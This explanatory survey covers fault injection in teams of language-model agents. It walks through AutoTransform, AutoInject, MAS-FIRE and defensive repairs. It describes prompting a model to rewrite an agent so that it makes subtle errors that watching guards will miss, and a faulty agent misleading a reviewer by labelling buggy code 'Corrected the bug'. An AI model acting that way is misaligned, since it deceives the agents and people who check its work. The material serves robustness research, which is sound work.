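# Fault injection in multi-agent language-model systems: faulty agents and faulty messages

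## Fault injection and teams of language-model agents

Fault injection tests a system by breaking part of it on purpose and recording what happens. Engineers developed the method for computer hardware and later applied it to networks and web services. Researchers now use it on multi-agent systems, in which several programs driven by large language models work on one task and send each other messages. A tester can either make an agent faulty or leave the agents alone and corrupt the messages between them.

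### Four agents and one task

A language-model agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and returns text, and an ordinary program around it. The program stores the agent's instructions, which set its role and rules, and its memory of earlier messages and results. At each step the program makes a model call, in which it sends the instructions, memory and any new input to the model and receives a response. If the response contains a request to use a tool, such as a database search, the program runs the tool and includes the result in the next call. Otherwise it sends the response on as a message or returns it as the final answer. In *MAS-FIRE*, a framework for injecting faults into teams of agents, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe the model as the core of the agent, which interprets instructions, reasons through sub-tasks and generates actions.

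Suppose an office wants a meeting room for 40 people on 12 May, for at most €600. A planner instructs a worker to find a room that is free on that date, has at least 40 seats and costs €600 or less. The worker searches a booking database and finds two free rooms, the Garden Room (30 seats, €400) and the Long Room (50 seats, €550). It reports the Long Room to a verifier, along with the price, the seat count and the conditions it was working to. The verifier checks the room against those conditions and passes the report to a decider, which makes the booking.

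Each agent here receives messages only from the one before it. A team's topology is the pattern of who sends messages to whom, in this case a chain. Researchers use names such as sequential, hierarchical and flat for common topologies, but the same name can mean different patterns in different studies, so it helps to check each study's own diagram. A clean run is a run of the task with no faults, and it serves as the baseline for runs of the same task on the same system with a fault.

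### Fault, error and failure

The standard vocabulary goes back to a 1980 joint committee on the terminology of fault-tolerant computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, refined and expanded it in 2004. The paper distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which people conflate in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

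Suppose the words "at least 40 seats" drop out of the planner's instruction on its way to the worker. The lost words are the fault. The worker now has a request with no minimum size, and this wrong state is the error. The worker picks the cheapest room, the Garden Room, and the verifier finds that it meets every condition in the report. The failure occurs when the decider books 30 seats for 40 people.

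The sequence does not always run to its end. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant as long as it produces no error, and they stress that many errors never reach the output. Errors can be stopped by redundancy or by luck. A verifier with its own copy of the office's request would have noticed the 30 seats. If another group had already booked the Garden Room for 12 May, the worker would have reported the Long Room despite the missing condition, and the booking would have been right.

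Whether the worker's wrong report counts as a failure or an error depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is the worker alone, reporting the wrong room is a failure, which Avižienis and colleagues would class as an external fault for the next component, the verifier. If the system is the whole team, the wrong report is an error propagating through it, and only the wrong booking counts as a failure. The wider boundary suits studies that score the team's final result.

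In work on agents, a "silent failure" is one in which the run continues with no rejection or alarm and ends in a wrong result. Avižienis and colleagues, in an older scheme, call this an "unsignaled" failure and use "silent failure" for one in which the system delivers no service at all.

### Why engineers inject faults

The mechanisms that protect a system against faults run only when a fault occurs, which is rare in a good system. An engineer who waits for real faults may wait for years and then discover a defect in the recovery code during an outage. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, built a tool called MESSALINE that injected faults at the circuit pins of a prototype. They tried it on part of a computerized railway interlocking, the equipment that keeps trains off conflicting routes, and on the communication system of Delta-4, a European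 project in fault-tolerant computing.

In a follow-up, *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) argue that injection makes errors and failures happen sooner, and so tests the protective mechanisms on the inputs they exist to handle. It can be used to find defects in those mechanisms or to estimate how well they work. The paper describes a test sequence by four sets: the faults, the activity that exercises the system while they are present, the readouts, and the measures that the experimenter computes from the readouts. In an experiment on the meeting-room team, the lost words are the fault, the office's request is the activity, the log of the run is the readout, and the share of correct bookings is the measure.

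Later tools injected faults into networks rather than circuits. NetEm, the Linux network emulator, goes back to a paper by Hemminger that the reference page *tc netem* dates to April 2005. It works on packets, each of which is only part of a message. According to *tc-netem(8)* in the Linux manual, NetEm can delay, lose, duplicate or corrupt packets, so that a developer can test a protocol under bad network conditions.

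*Gremlin* (Heorhiadi, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2016) injects faults into whole messages between microservices, the small web services that together make up a large application. Its three basic actions are to abort a message and return an error code to the sender, to delay the message, or to modify its content. A tester might specify in a short recipe that service B is overloaded and that service A should retry no more than five times. Gremlin then delays B's replies or answers "service unavailable" in B's place, while B keeps working normally, and checks from the traffic whether A kept to the limit. Developers at IBM used the tool to find unhandled failure cases in an enterprise application. The outages that motivated it include one at Twilio in 2013, when a database failure led the billing service to charge customers repeatedly.

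Netflix had meanwhile begun injecting faults into its live systems. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, traces this practice, called chaos engineering, to the company's Simian Army, a set of tools that caused failures to test whether the service would keep working. According to *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019), Netflix hopes that if the service that processes user ratings fails, the rest of the system will cope and the user will not notice. Heorhiadi and colleagues objected that tools such as Netflix's Chaos Monkey inject unpredictable faults automatically but leave people to check by hand whether the services survived as expected. This objection applies more strongly to teams of agents, because checking whether they handled a fault well often means reading what they wrote.

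### Faulty processes and faulty links

A distributed system consists of running programs, called processes, and links that carry messages between them. Either can be faulty, and engineers sort the faults into a few classes. The table applies these classes to the worker and to its link with the verifier.

| Class of fault | Faulty process | Faulty link |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The worker stops and sends nothing more | The connection goes down for good |
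| Omission | The worker skips one report | The link loses one report |
| Timing | The worker finishes its report too late | The link holds the report back |
| Arbitrary (Byzantine) | The worker gives the Garden Room 50 seats | The link changes "30 seats" to "50 seats" |

The last class is the widest, since it allows any behaviour. Avižienis and colleagues use "Byzantine" more narrowly, for failures that different recipients perceive differently, as when the worker reports 30 seats to one agent and 50 to another.

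In every row, the verifier receives much the same thing in both columns. Heorhiadi and colleagues report this for services, where trouble in a remote service and trouble in the network both reach the caller as late replies, error codes, invalid replies or failed connections. Their method relies on this similarity to imitate an overloaded service by manipulating only its messages. The difference still matters to whoever repairs the system, because resending a lost report will help, while asking a broken worker to repeat itself may not. This ambiguity also exists in research on agents, since many studies simulate a faulty agent by rewriting its finished output, which is technically an interception of a message.

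### What natural language changes

Conventional services exchange messages in fixed formats. If a required field is missing or some bytes are scrambled, a format check or checksum can reject the message and the sender can try again. Agents mostly exchange prose. When a request loses a condition, what remains can still be a well-formed sentence, such as "Find a room that is free on 12 May, at €600 or less", with nothing to show that anything is missing. Jia and colleagues argue that failures in such teams therefore seldom appear as crashes, and that the system instead keeps running with made-up facts, misread instructions or drifting reasoning.

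In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected communication faults into teams of agents. Of the 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal that anything had gone wrong. The share was 76.2% when the fault had removed part of a message's content. The difference makes sense, because a timer can catch a message that never arrives but not one that arrives shortened. Both figures depend on the researchers' mix of faults and the checks in their workflows, so they are not estimates of how often agents fail silently in ordinary use.

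Writing messages in prose can also help agents handle faults. If a request for a meeting room omits the number of people, the worker that receives it might ask for the number, whereas a fixed-format service would do so only if a programmer had foreseen the omission. Jia and colleagues observed some recoveries that came from the agents' own reasoning and others that came from the system's mechanisms, rules or prompts.

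### Where a fault can enter

An injection point is the exact place and moment at which a tester introduces a fault. The worker in the example has five injection points.

- Instructions: the tester changes the worker's standing text before the run, say by adding that the size of a room does not matter. Jia and colleagues do this by merging conflicting roles into one agent's instructions, or by ordering an agent to accept everything from another as true.
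- Model response: the model returns its text and the tester alters it before the worker's program acts on it, so that the worker searches for 21 May.
- Outgoing message: the worker has finished its report, and the tester rewrites the text before it leaves.
- Delivery: the report leaves the worker intact, and the tester loses, delays, duplicates, misroutes or alters it on the way to the verifier.
- Tool result: the database search returns a timeout or half a list. Gupta injected faults of this kind into single agents. Those of a simple design, which alternates between reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of the 47 faults they met.

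Zhou and colleagues label each injection point by what the message carries. In the example, the planner's instruction to the worker would be an action request, the database's answer an observation, and the worker's report to the verifier an evidence handoff. They don't alter the first message, which starts the team's work, because without it there may be no teamwork to study.

If the worker gives up before writing a report, a fault that the tester scheduled for that report never takes effect, and Zhou and colleagues record it as not applied. Arlat and colleagues, in the 1993 paper, describe another case, in which the fault is in place but the system's activity never triggers it. For example, a task that involves no catering would never trigger a false rule about catering in the worker's instructions. Counting either kind of run as a survival would make the team look more robust than it is.

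### Accidents and attacks

All the faults described so far could be accidents. Avižienis and colleagues call an external fault an attack when somebody introduces it to do harm, and say it usually needs a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one in. The database might list the Garden Room with 50 seats because of a software bug, or because the owner wants the booking and entered a false number. The worker reads the same record either way. But the owner can look for an entry that no agent checks, word it to get past the verifier, and try again if the first attempt fails. How well a team handles random accidents is therefore a poor guide to how well it would withstand an attacker. Heorhiadi and colleagues excluded malicious attacks from their tests.

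### Counting what a fault costs

Measuring a fault's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it. Suppose a team attempts 100 tasks twice, once without the fault and once with it. The team solves 80 tasks without the fault. With the fault it solves 64, including 60 of those 80 and 4 of the 20 it failed without it.

Retained success is the share of the tasks solved in the clean run that the team still solves with the fault:

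retained success = 60 / 80 = 75%

Its complement is the clean-conditional loss:

clean-conditional loss = 20 / 80 = 25%

The plain success rate fell by only 16 points, from 80% to 64%, because the 4 new successes offset some of the 20 losses. Agents do not produce the same text every time, so a few tasks would switch between success and failure even across two clean runs. Dividing by the clean successes also makes strong and weak teams comparable. A second team that solves 40 tasks clean, and 24 of those with the fault, loses fewer tasks than the first (16 against 20), but its retained success is lower (60% against 75%).

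Both measures describe runs in which the fault is present, but they don't measure how often it occurs. Arlat and colleagues said in 1993 that their own estimates had the same limitation and must be combined with the rate at which faults occur to describe a system's dependability. If the fault in the example occurred in one run in fifty, a clean-conditional loss of 25% would cause about one in two hundred of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded to fail. The fault rate would have to come from records of real use.

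## Simulating a faulty agent by rewriting its instructions or its output

To study how a team copes with an incompetent member, a tester needs an agent that reliably makes mistakes. Huang, Zhou and colleagues built two tools for simulating one in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (ICML 2025). AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that it makes errors. AutoInject does not change the agent, but puts errors into its messages before the other agents read them. The researchers ran both tools on the same teams and tasks, so the damage each one does can be compared.

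### AutoTransform

AutoTransform passes an agent's profile, the text that sets its role, to a language model. The model produces a faulty version in three steps:

1. It reads the profile and works out what task the agent has.
2. It lists ways to get that task wrong that the other agents are unlikely to notice.
3. It rewrites the profile so that the agent still appears to do its job but makes errors of the kinds on the list.

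Huang and colleagues use a single prompt for all three steps. In it, they tell the model that guards are watching what the agent writes but will not look at its profile. The profile can therefore openly include instructions to make errors, but the errors themselves have to be subtle.

For the worker in the meeting-room team, the model might list errors such as counting standing places as seats or quoting a price before tax. The new profile would include instructions to make these errors without mentioning them. The worker would then search the database as before and report that the Garden Room holds 50 people. Since the profile goes into every model call, the fault lasts for the whole run.

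The tester has little control over how many errors the agent makes. When Huang and colleagues used AutoTransform to ask for syntax errors in 20% of an agent's lines of code, GPT-3.5 put them in 1.56% of lines on average. With a target of 40%, the average was 9.49%, and individual results ranged from 0% to 90.1%.

### AutoInject

AutoInject rewrites a chosen agent's output, and the tester controls how much it changes with two parameters. P_m is the probability that the tool corrupts any given message from that agent, and P_e is the share of lines or sentences it replaces in each corrupted message. By default, P_m is 1.0 and P_e is 0.2, so the tool replaces a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message the agent sends.

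A language model receives a description of the task, the type of error and the original line, and writes a faulty line to replace it. In code, the new line must lead to a wrong result, and in mathematics it must change the calculation. When the task is to judge which of two chatbots gave the better answer, the new sentence must reverse the judgement. For example, praise for a "more comprehensive" answer becomes a complaint that the answer is one-sided.

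Suppose the worker in the meeting-room team sends ten reports of five sentences each. At the default settings AutoInject corrupts all ten and replaces one sentence in each, perhaps changing "The Long Room has 50 seats" to "The Long Room has 30 seats". That is 10 sentences out of 50. If the tester lowers P_m to 0.4, the tool corrupts about four reports, or 4 sentences out of 50. For messages of equal length:

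expected share of text corrupted = P_m × P_e = 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%

A tester could also reach 8% by setting P_m to 0.2 and P_e to 0.4, which puts two wrong sentences into each of two reports. The worker itself is not faulty in any of these cases, so one could also class AutoInject as a message fault.

### Six teams and four tasks

Huang and colleagues took six existing multi-agent frameworks, two for each of three structures, and made one agent faulty at a time.

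| Structure | Team | Number of agents | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer |
| Linear | Self-collaboration | 3 | Coder | Tester |
| Flat | Camel | 2 | Assistant | User |
| Flat | SPP | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI assistant |
| Hierarchical | MAD | 3 | Debater | Judge |
| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | 4 | Solver | Critic |

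In MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, agents work in sequence, each building on the previous agent's output. In Camel, a "user" agent gives instructions to an "assistant" agent and has it refine its answers. SPP uses a single model that plays several personas. In MAD, two agents debate in front of a judge. AgentVerse recruits experts for each task and has a critic check the solution.

The researchers draw the three structures as A→B→C, A↔B↔C and A→(B↔C). Their formal definitions do not quite match the drawings. They define a flat team as one in which every agent exchanges messages with every other, but the drawing has no link between A and C. They define a hierarchical team as a tree without loops, but in the drawing B and C send messages to each other. The six frameworks are a better guide to what the labels mean in this study.

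The teams attempted 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous Chinese sentences to translate into English, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to judge. The Self-collaboration and SPP teams attempted only the programming problems. Each task was scored from 0 to 100. Each team ran entirely on GPT-3.5 or entirely on GPT-4o, and the healthy agents did not know that one agent in their team was faulty. GPT-3.5 wrote the faulty profiles and the injected errors for both the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o teams.

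### Losses by structure

The table gives the average scores over all tasks.

| Model and fault | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, clean | 55.62 | 54.37 | 53.00 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | 38.24 | 43.93 | 46.57 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoInject | 38.27 | 40.25 | 48.12 |
| GPT-4o, clean | 67.18 | 67.52 | 67.79 |
| GPT-4o, AutoTransform | 30.08 | 56.92 | 60.83 |
| GPT-4o, AutoInject | 44.14 | 60.51 | 64.01 |

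Averaged over both models and both tools, the hierarchical teams lost 5.5 points, the flat teams 10.5 and the linear teams 23.7. The order was the same in all four comparisons. These figures are differences in points, although the abstract prints them as percentages.

The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2%. These are the GPT-3.5 losses as a share of the clean score (6.43 / 53.00 for AutoTransform and 4.88 / 53.00 for AutoInject). The abstract of a January 2025 draft also used 9.2%, so Huang and colleagues probably updated the abstract but forgot to update the conclusion.

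Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical result to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the answer and can pick a good one. In a linear team, the faulty coder writes the only version. This explanation fits MAD, whose judge hears a healthy debater as well as the faulty one. But then the benefit may come from having a second answer rather than from hierarchy itself.

Much of the hierarchical advantage in programming also comes from one framework, MAD, with only two teams tested per structure. With AutoInject on GPT-3.5, MAD lost 8.5 points, while AgentVerse, the other hierarchical team, lost 23.2, the same as MetaGPT, a linear team. AgentVerse started from a higher score than MetaGPT, so its relative loss was smaller (32% against 46%).

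Each framework also kept its own code and role descriptions, which the researchers acknowledge mixes the effect of structure with the effect of prompt design. They therefore also tested two teams of four GPT-3.5 agents on arithmetic questions. One team had a leader and three workers, and in the other all four agents talked to each other. The score of the team with a leader fell from 36 to 30 under AutoTransform and to 28 under AutoInject. The score of the team without a leader fell from 28 to 20 and 16. This is a fairer test of structure, but it is small. If the researchers used the same 50 questions as in the main experiment, each question is worth two points, so the team with a leader lost three questions under AutoTransform and four under AutoInject, while the other team lost four and six.

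They also tried Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B. Hierarchical teams again lost the least, 9.2 points under AutoTransform and 20.5 under AutoInject. Linear teams lost more than flat ones under AutoTransform (61.9 points versus 37.8) but less under AutoInject (35.1 versus 40.2).

### Losses by task

Scores fell most on programming, by an average of 22.6 points. They fell by 9.9 on arithmetic, 5.4 on judging chatbot answers and 4.7 on translation. Huang and colleagues attribute the differences to how rigorous the tasks are. One wrong line can break a program, while a translation with one clumsy phrase still earns most of its score.

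The gap between programming and arithmetic is partly due to the teams' different starting scores. Without faults, they averaged about 73 in programming and 42 in arithmetic, so their scores fell by about 31% in programming and 23% in arithmetic. Retained success would be a better basis for comparison, but calculating it requires the outcome of each problem with and without the fault, and the published tables contain only averages.

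### More bad messages or worse ones

AutoInject can vary the amount of error it injects. The researchers did this on programming tasks, with all six teams running on GPT-3.5. Without injected errors, the teams' average score was 64.73.

| P_m | P_e | Expected share of text corrupted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4% | 60.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 8% | 52.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 53.05 |
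| 0.6 | 0.2 | 12% | 47.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 12% | 53.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 20% | 39.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 40% | 29.86 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% | 22.75 |

(For the default setting, P_m = 1.0 and P_e = 0.2, the paper's own version of this table has an average of 48.44. The six team scores beside it average 39.15, which is also the figure elsewhere in the paper.)

Huang and colleagues conclude that the number of faulty messages matters more than the number of errors in each. The third column can be used to check this because it pairs settings with the same total corruption. At 8%, the two settings score practically the same. At 12%, the setting that spreads the errors over more messages scores six points lower. The conclusion therefore holds only at 12%.

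They attribute the difference to agents noticing messages that are full of errors. When P_e rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with P_m at 0.2, three of the six teams improved, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for a correction. With P_m at 1.0, the average kept falling as P_e rose. At that setting AutoInject also corrupts the correction, so asking for one helps much less.

### Syntactic and semantic errors

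A syntactic error breaks the rules of the programming language, for example by leaving out a bracket. A semantic error leaves a valid program that computes the wrong thing, such as a loop that starts at 1 when it should start at 0. Huang and colleagues define syntactic errors as mistakes that "violate logical or factual correctness", which would suit semantic errors better, and they seem to have mixed up the two in the writing. In their prompts for AutoInject, however, they use the terms in the ordinary sense, requesting missing colons, missing parentheses and misspellings as syntactic errors, and bugs that give wrong results as semantic errors. Readers can therefore interpret the results in the ordinary sense too.

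Semantic errors lowered the average programming score from 64.73 to 39.15, and syntactic errors lowered it to 47.78. The researchers suggest that models have seen so much correct code in training that broken syntax stands out, while a semantic error looks like normal code. Self-collaboration also runs its code through a compiler, which rejects invalid programs, so its score barely changed with syntactic errors (76.2 to 75.6) but fell to 40.9 with semantic ones. SPP and AgentVerse, however, did worse with syntactic errors than with semantic ones.

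The researchers also sorted 80 of AutoInject's programming errors by type but do not say how. The largest groups were index and range mistakes (23) and wrong calculations (20). Six were infinite loops.

### Why the stronger model did worse under AutoTransform

On GPT-3.5, AutoInject reduced the teams' performance by 12.12 points on average and AutoTransform by 11.42. On GPT-4o, the reductions were 11.28 points for AutoInject and 18.22 for AutoTransform. The loss under AutoTransform was therefore more than half again as large on GPT-4o, even though it is the better model.

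Huang and colleagues give two reasons why AutoTransform did relatively little damage on GPT-3.5. As the conversation grew longer, the faulty agents lost track of their instructions to make errors and began following teammates' requests to fix them. Some agents never produced errors because they could not come up with any subtle enough. AutoInject introduces errors in either case. GPT-4o is better at following instructions, including bad ones, so its faulty agents kept making subtle errors. A small loss under AutoTransform can therefore mean either that the team is robust or that the faulty agent made few or no errors.

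Their results for a single GPT-3.5 agent support the first reason. With no teammates to correct it, the agent's programming score fell from 58.41 to 3.92 under AutoTransform and to 15.24 under AutoInject. GPT-3.5 could evidently follow a bad profile when it worked alone.

The stronger model may also have made AutoTransform's errors harder to catch. In one example, a reviewing agent spots a bug in a short program but approves the code when the same bug comes with the comment "Corrected the bug". All six teams could be misled this way. An agent that is trying to mislead can write such comments and build its whole message around the error, whereas AutoInject only replaces individual lines and leaves the rest of the message as a healthy agent wrote it.

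GPT-3.5 wrote AutoInject's errors even when the team ran on GPT-4o, so a weaker model's errors were tested on a stronger model. Under AutoTransform, GPT-3.5 wrote only the profile, and GPT-4o then made the errors. Some of the difference between the two methods on GPT-4o may therefore come from which model wrote the errors rather than from the method.

The GPT-3.5 half of the reversal is also fragile. The gap is only 0.7 points and comes entirely from the flat teams. The two tools did equal damage in linear teams, and AutoTransform did slightly more in hierarchical ones. Averaging by task instead of by structure makes AutoTransform the more damaging tool on GPT-3.5 as well, with a loss of 9.42 points against 9.07. The increase on GPT-4o appears with either average, though it comes mostly from the linear teams, which lost 37 points.

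### When injected errors helped

Some teams did better with a faulty agent than without one. The researchers list this result for 10 of the 36 combinations of team, task and model under AutoInject, and for one under AutoTransform. The largest gain was 12.1%, when MAD judged chatbot answers using GPT-3.5.

Huang and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In one, which they call "double checking", an obvious error leads another agent to ask for a new version, which also repairs mistakes that were there before. In one case, a Camel agent had written a Fibonacci function that returned the wrong value for the first number, and AutoInject added another error just below. The other agent complained only about the injected error, but the rewritten function had neither error.

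The other explanation is "divergent thinking". The agents in a debate all run on the same model and can repeat the same arguments. A glaring error gives them something new to disagree about. Both explanations require other agents to notice the errors, which would explain why AutoTransform, whose errors are subtle, almost never helped.

Some of the gains are probably due to chance. Eight of the ten under AutoInject were in translation and in judging chatbot answers, where errors generally had little effect on scores, and the tables have no error bars. The gain is more convincing for MAD on GPT-3.5 with syntactic errors in programming, where the score rose from 62.2 to 67.1, or about eight more problems out of 164.

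### Faulty workers and faulty planners

In the main experiments, the faulty agent does the work itself. Huang and colleagues also used AutoTransform on agents that assign work to others. In Camel, the programming score was 25.3 with a faulty user agent, which gives the instructions, and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. In MetaGPT, it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. They conclude that errors by higher-level agents do more damage, since an assistant whose role is to follow instructions has trouble recognising bad ones.

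The figures for the two workers are suspect because they are identical to the AutoInject scores for the same agents elsewhere in the paper. Another table gives a different score, 32.5, for the faulty Camel assistant under AutoTransform. If 32.5 is right, the difference in Camel is larger than the researchers claim. The paper has no second figure to check the MetaGPT score against.

An experiment with two faulty agents gives some further support. In AgentVerse under AutoTransform, arithmetic accuracy was 16% with only a faulty solver, 14% when the critic was also faulty, and 2% when the planner was faulty instead of the critic. Under AutoInject the figures were 20%, 14% and 12%, and the gap between critic and planner may be no more than a single question. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on teams of a planner and an executor, also found that corrupting the planner is particularly damaging,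 because a corrupted executor typically spoils only sub-tasks.

### Challenger and Inspector

Huang and colleagues tested two repairs, each modelled on one of the tools. The Challenger changes the agents' profiles, as AutoTransform does. It warns every agent that a malicious agent is taking part and has it check each message it receives for deliberate errors. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts messages between agents, as AutoInject does. It reads each new message along with the conversation so far and rewrites the message if it finds such errors.

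They tried both on the programming task with one linear and one flat team.

| Team and fault | No repair | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration, clean | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Self-collaboration, AutoTransform | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Self-collaboration, AutoInject | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| Camel, clean | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| Camel, AutoTransform | 32.5 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.7 |
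| Camel, AutoInject | 29.3 | 40.2 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

The abstract says that the repairs recover up to 96.4% of the errors. The figure is in fact the share of lost performance that Self-collaboration regained under AutoTransform with both repairs in place:

(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 96.4%

Under AutoInject the same team regained 93%. Camel regained only 55% under AutoTransform and 59% under AutoInject, so it still lost more than 13 points with both repairs. Huang and colleagues give a fairer summary on their conference slides, where they claim only that the repairs "can recover partial performance".

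Neither repair was consistently better against either tool. In Self-collaboration, the Inspector did better against AutoTransform and the Challenger did better against AutoInject, while in Camel the reverse was true. False alarms seem to have done little harm. Scores for teams with no faulty agent fell by at most 1.6 points, even though the Challenger told their agents that one of them was malicious. But a real team would rarely get such a specific warning, and an agent that makes honest mistakes may not look malicious.

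### Evidence from later teams

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now several generations old, so the scores above are mainly of historical interest. It is unclear whether the patterns still hold. Later papers, such as *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), still cite the advantage of hierarchical teams, but citing the result doesn't show that it holds for newer models.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on three newer Qwen models. They put factual errors into either one agent's input or the task input that all the agents share, without using AutoTransform or AutoInject. They tested six team designs, including a sequential, a hierarchical and a debating one, on questions that required facts from several documents.

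On average, errors in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points, while errors in the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27. The largest model had the highest accuracy without injected errors in every design, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the errors were in the shared input, so here too a better model did not guarantee a more robust team.

The loss when one agent reads something false is smaller than most of the losses Huang and colleagues found. The tasks and models differ, but the errors are also injected at different points. An agent that reads something false can still notice and correct it, whereas AutoInject corrupts the text after the agent has finished writing it. The large loss from shared errors also fits the idea that a second answer protects a team, because when every agent has read the same false statement, a second answer is likely to repeat it.

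## Faults in an agent's setup, reasoning and model calls

AutoTransform and AutoInject both simulate an agent that does its work badly. An agent can also fail because its role is unclear, part of its memory is missing, or its language model's provider returns an incomplete reply. Researchers inject these faults at different levels, from the text of an agent's instructions to the numbers inside its model.

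### The fifteen faults of MAS-FIRE

MAS-FIRE (Jia and colleagues, February 2026) has 15 types of fault and three mechanisms for injecting them. Prompt modification changes the text that an agent or a whole team starts from. Response rewriting changes an agent's output before a teammate or a tool receives it. Message routing manipulation changes where a message goes or how often it arrives, but not its text. The table applies each fault to the meeting-room team.

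| Mechanism | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt modification | Role Ambiguity | The worker's instructions also make it the verifier |
| Prompt modification | Blind Trust | The verifier's instructions tell it to accept everything from the worker as true |
| Prompt modification | Instruction Logic Conflict | The office's request asks for 40 seats in a room with at most 30 |
| Prompt modification | Instruction Ambiguity | The office's request asks for "a suitable room" |
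| Response rewriting | Inexecutable Plan | The plan sends the worker to a catering agent that does not exist |
| Response rewriting | Critical Information Loss | The plan no longer mentions the €600 limit |
| Response rewriting | Memory Loss | The worker loses the early messages of the conversation |
| Response rewriting | Context Length Violation | The worker has only a heavily compressed history to work from |
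| Response rewriting | Hallucination | The worker's report gives the Garden Room 50 seats |
| Response rewriting | Tool Selection Error | The worker searches the web instead of the booking database |
| Response rewriting | Parameter Filling Error | The worker searches for 21 May |
| Response rewriting | Parameter Format Error | The worker's search request lacks a bracket |
| Message routing | Message Cycle | The worker's report comes back to the worker |
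| Message routing | Message Storm | The verifier receives the same report many times |
| Message routing | Broadcast Amplification | The worker's report goes to agents that have no use for it |

GPT-5-mini writes the faults that have to make sense as text, such as a false seat count. Ordinary code makes the other changes, such as deleting old messages or breaking the format of a tool request.

Jia and colleagues class the rewriting faults as faults within an agent and all the others as faults between agents. These labels describe where the imitated problem occurs, which may differ from where the tester injects the fault. Blind Trust counts as a fault between agents, but the tester creates it by editing one agent's instructions. Critical Information Loss imitates a planner that leaves out a condition, but the tester deletes the condition from the planner's finished output, much as AutoInject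 would. The two instruction faults alter the user's request before any agent reads it, so the whole team starts from the same faulty request.

### Three teams and their scores

The researchers tested three teams, MetaGPT, Camel and Table-Critic, each on a different kind of task. The study by Huang and colleagues also includes MetaGPT and Camel. Table-Critic answers questions about tables. A generator writes an answer with its reasoning, a judge checks it, and if the judge finds an error, other agents revise the answer.

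| Team | Tasks | Clean success, GPT-5 | Clean success, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 164 programming problems | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Table-Critic | 400 questions about tables | 87.0% | 78.3% |
| Camel | 251 tasks in a simulated web shop | 37.8% | 33.0% |

Their main measure, the robustness score, is the same as retained success in the first section. Camel solves few tasks when no faults are injected, so its scores are based on only about 95 tasks with GPT-5 and 83 with DeepSeek-V3.

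MetaGPT, which works in sequence, differs greatly from Table-Critic, which has a loop for checking and revising. The ranges below cover both models and, in the last row, both instruction faults.

| Fault | Retained success, MetaGPT | Retained success, Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Inexecutable Plan | 44–56% | Above 89% |
| Role Ambiguity | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Blind Trust | 0% | 6–71% |
| Instruction faults | At most 13.7% | 17–41% |

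Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to Table-Critic's closed loop, in which a judge can send a bad answer back. In MetaGPT's linear workflow, one bad plan holds up everything after it. This explanation is plausible, but MetaGPT was writing programs while Table-Critic was answering questions about tables, where a nonsensical plan may matter less. According to the paper's abstract, closed-loop designs neutralise over 40% of the faults that cause collapse in linear workflows. That figure seems to come from the gap of about 45 points in the first row. If so, it is a difference in retained success under one fault, not a share of faults.

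MetaGPT kept over 90% of its tasks under Critical Information Loss, compared with about 67% for Camel. MetaGPT's agents share a pool of messages, so an agent that receives an incomplete plan can look up the missing part, while Camel's two agents have only their conversation. MetaGPT and Table-Critic also generally kept over 90% when faced with malformed tool requests and wrong parameters, because a failed call returns an error and the agent tries again. Camel has no comparable retry mechanism and scored lower.

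The very low scores for instruction faults need careful interpretation. If the tester replaces "sort by revenue descending" with "organize the data appropriately", no team can know which order the user wanted, and the best response is to ask. Several agents recognised that a request was vague or contradictory but had no way to ask the user. A wrong guess then counts against the team just as an unnoticed error would. Some conflicts are also milder than intended. One request meant to be unsatisfiable calls for a 10% discount on orders over $100 but says the discount must not exceed $5, which many programmers would read as a discount with a cap.

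The three communication faults left message content intact. Jia and colleagues could inject them only into MetaGPT, since the other two agent teams have no separate communication module. MetaGPT kept over 93% of its tasks, because its code filters out repeated and misdirected messages before an agent reads them. The researchers call communication faults the least destructive category, but that category did not include lost, late or altered messages.

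### Blind Trust and the obedient judge

In Table-Critic, the Blind Trust fault takes two injections. The tester first instructs the judge to accept the generator's answers without checking them, then inserts errors into the generator's reasoning, so the team can recover only if the judge ignores the instruction.

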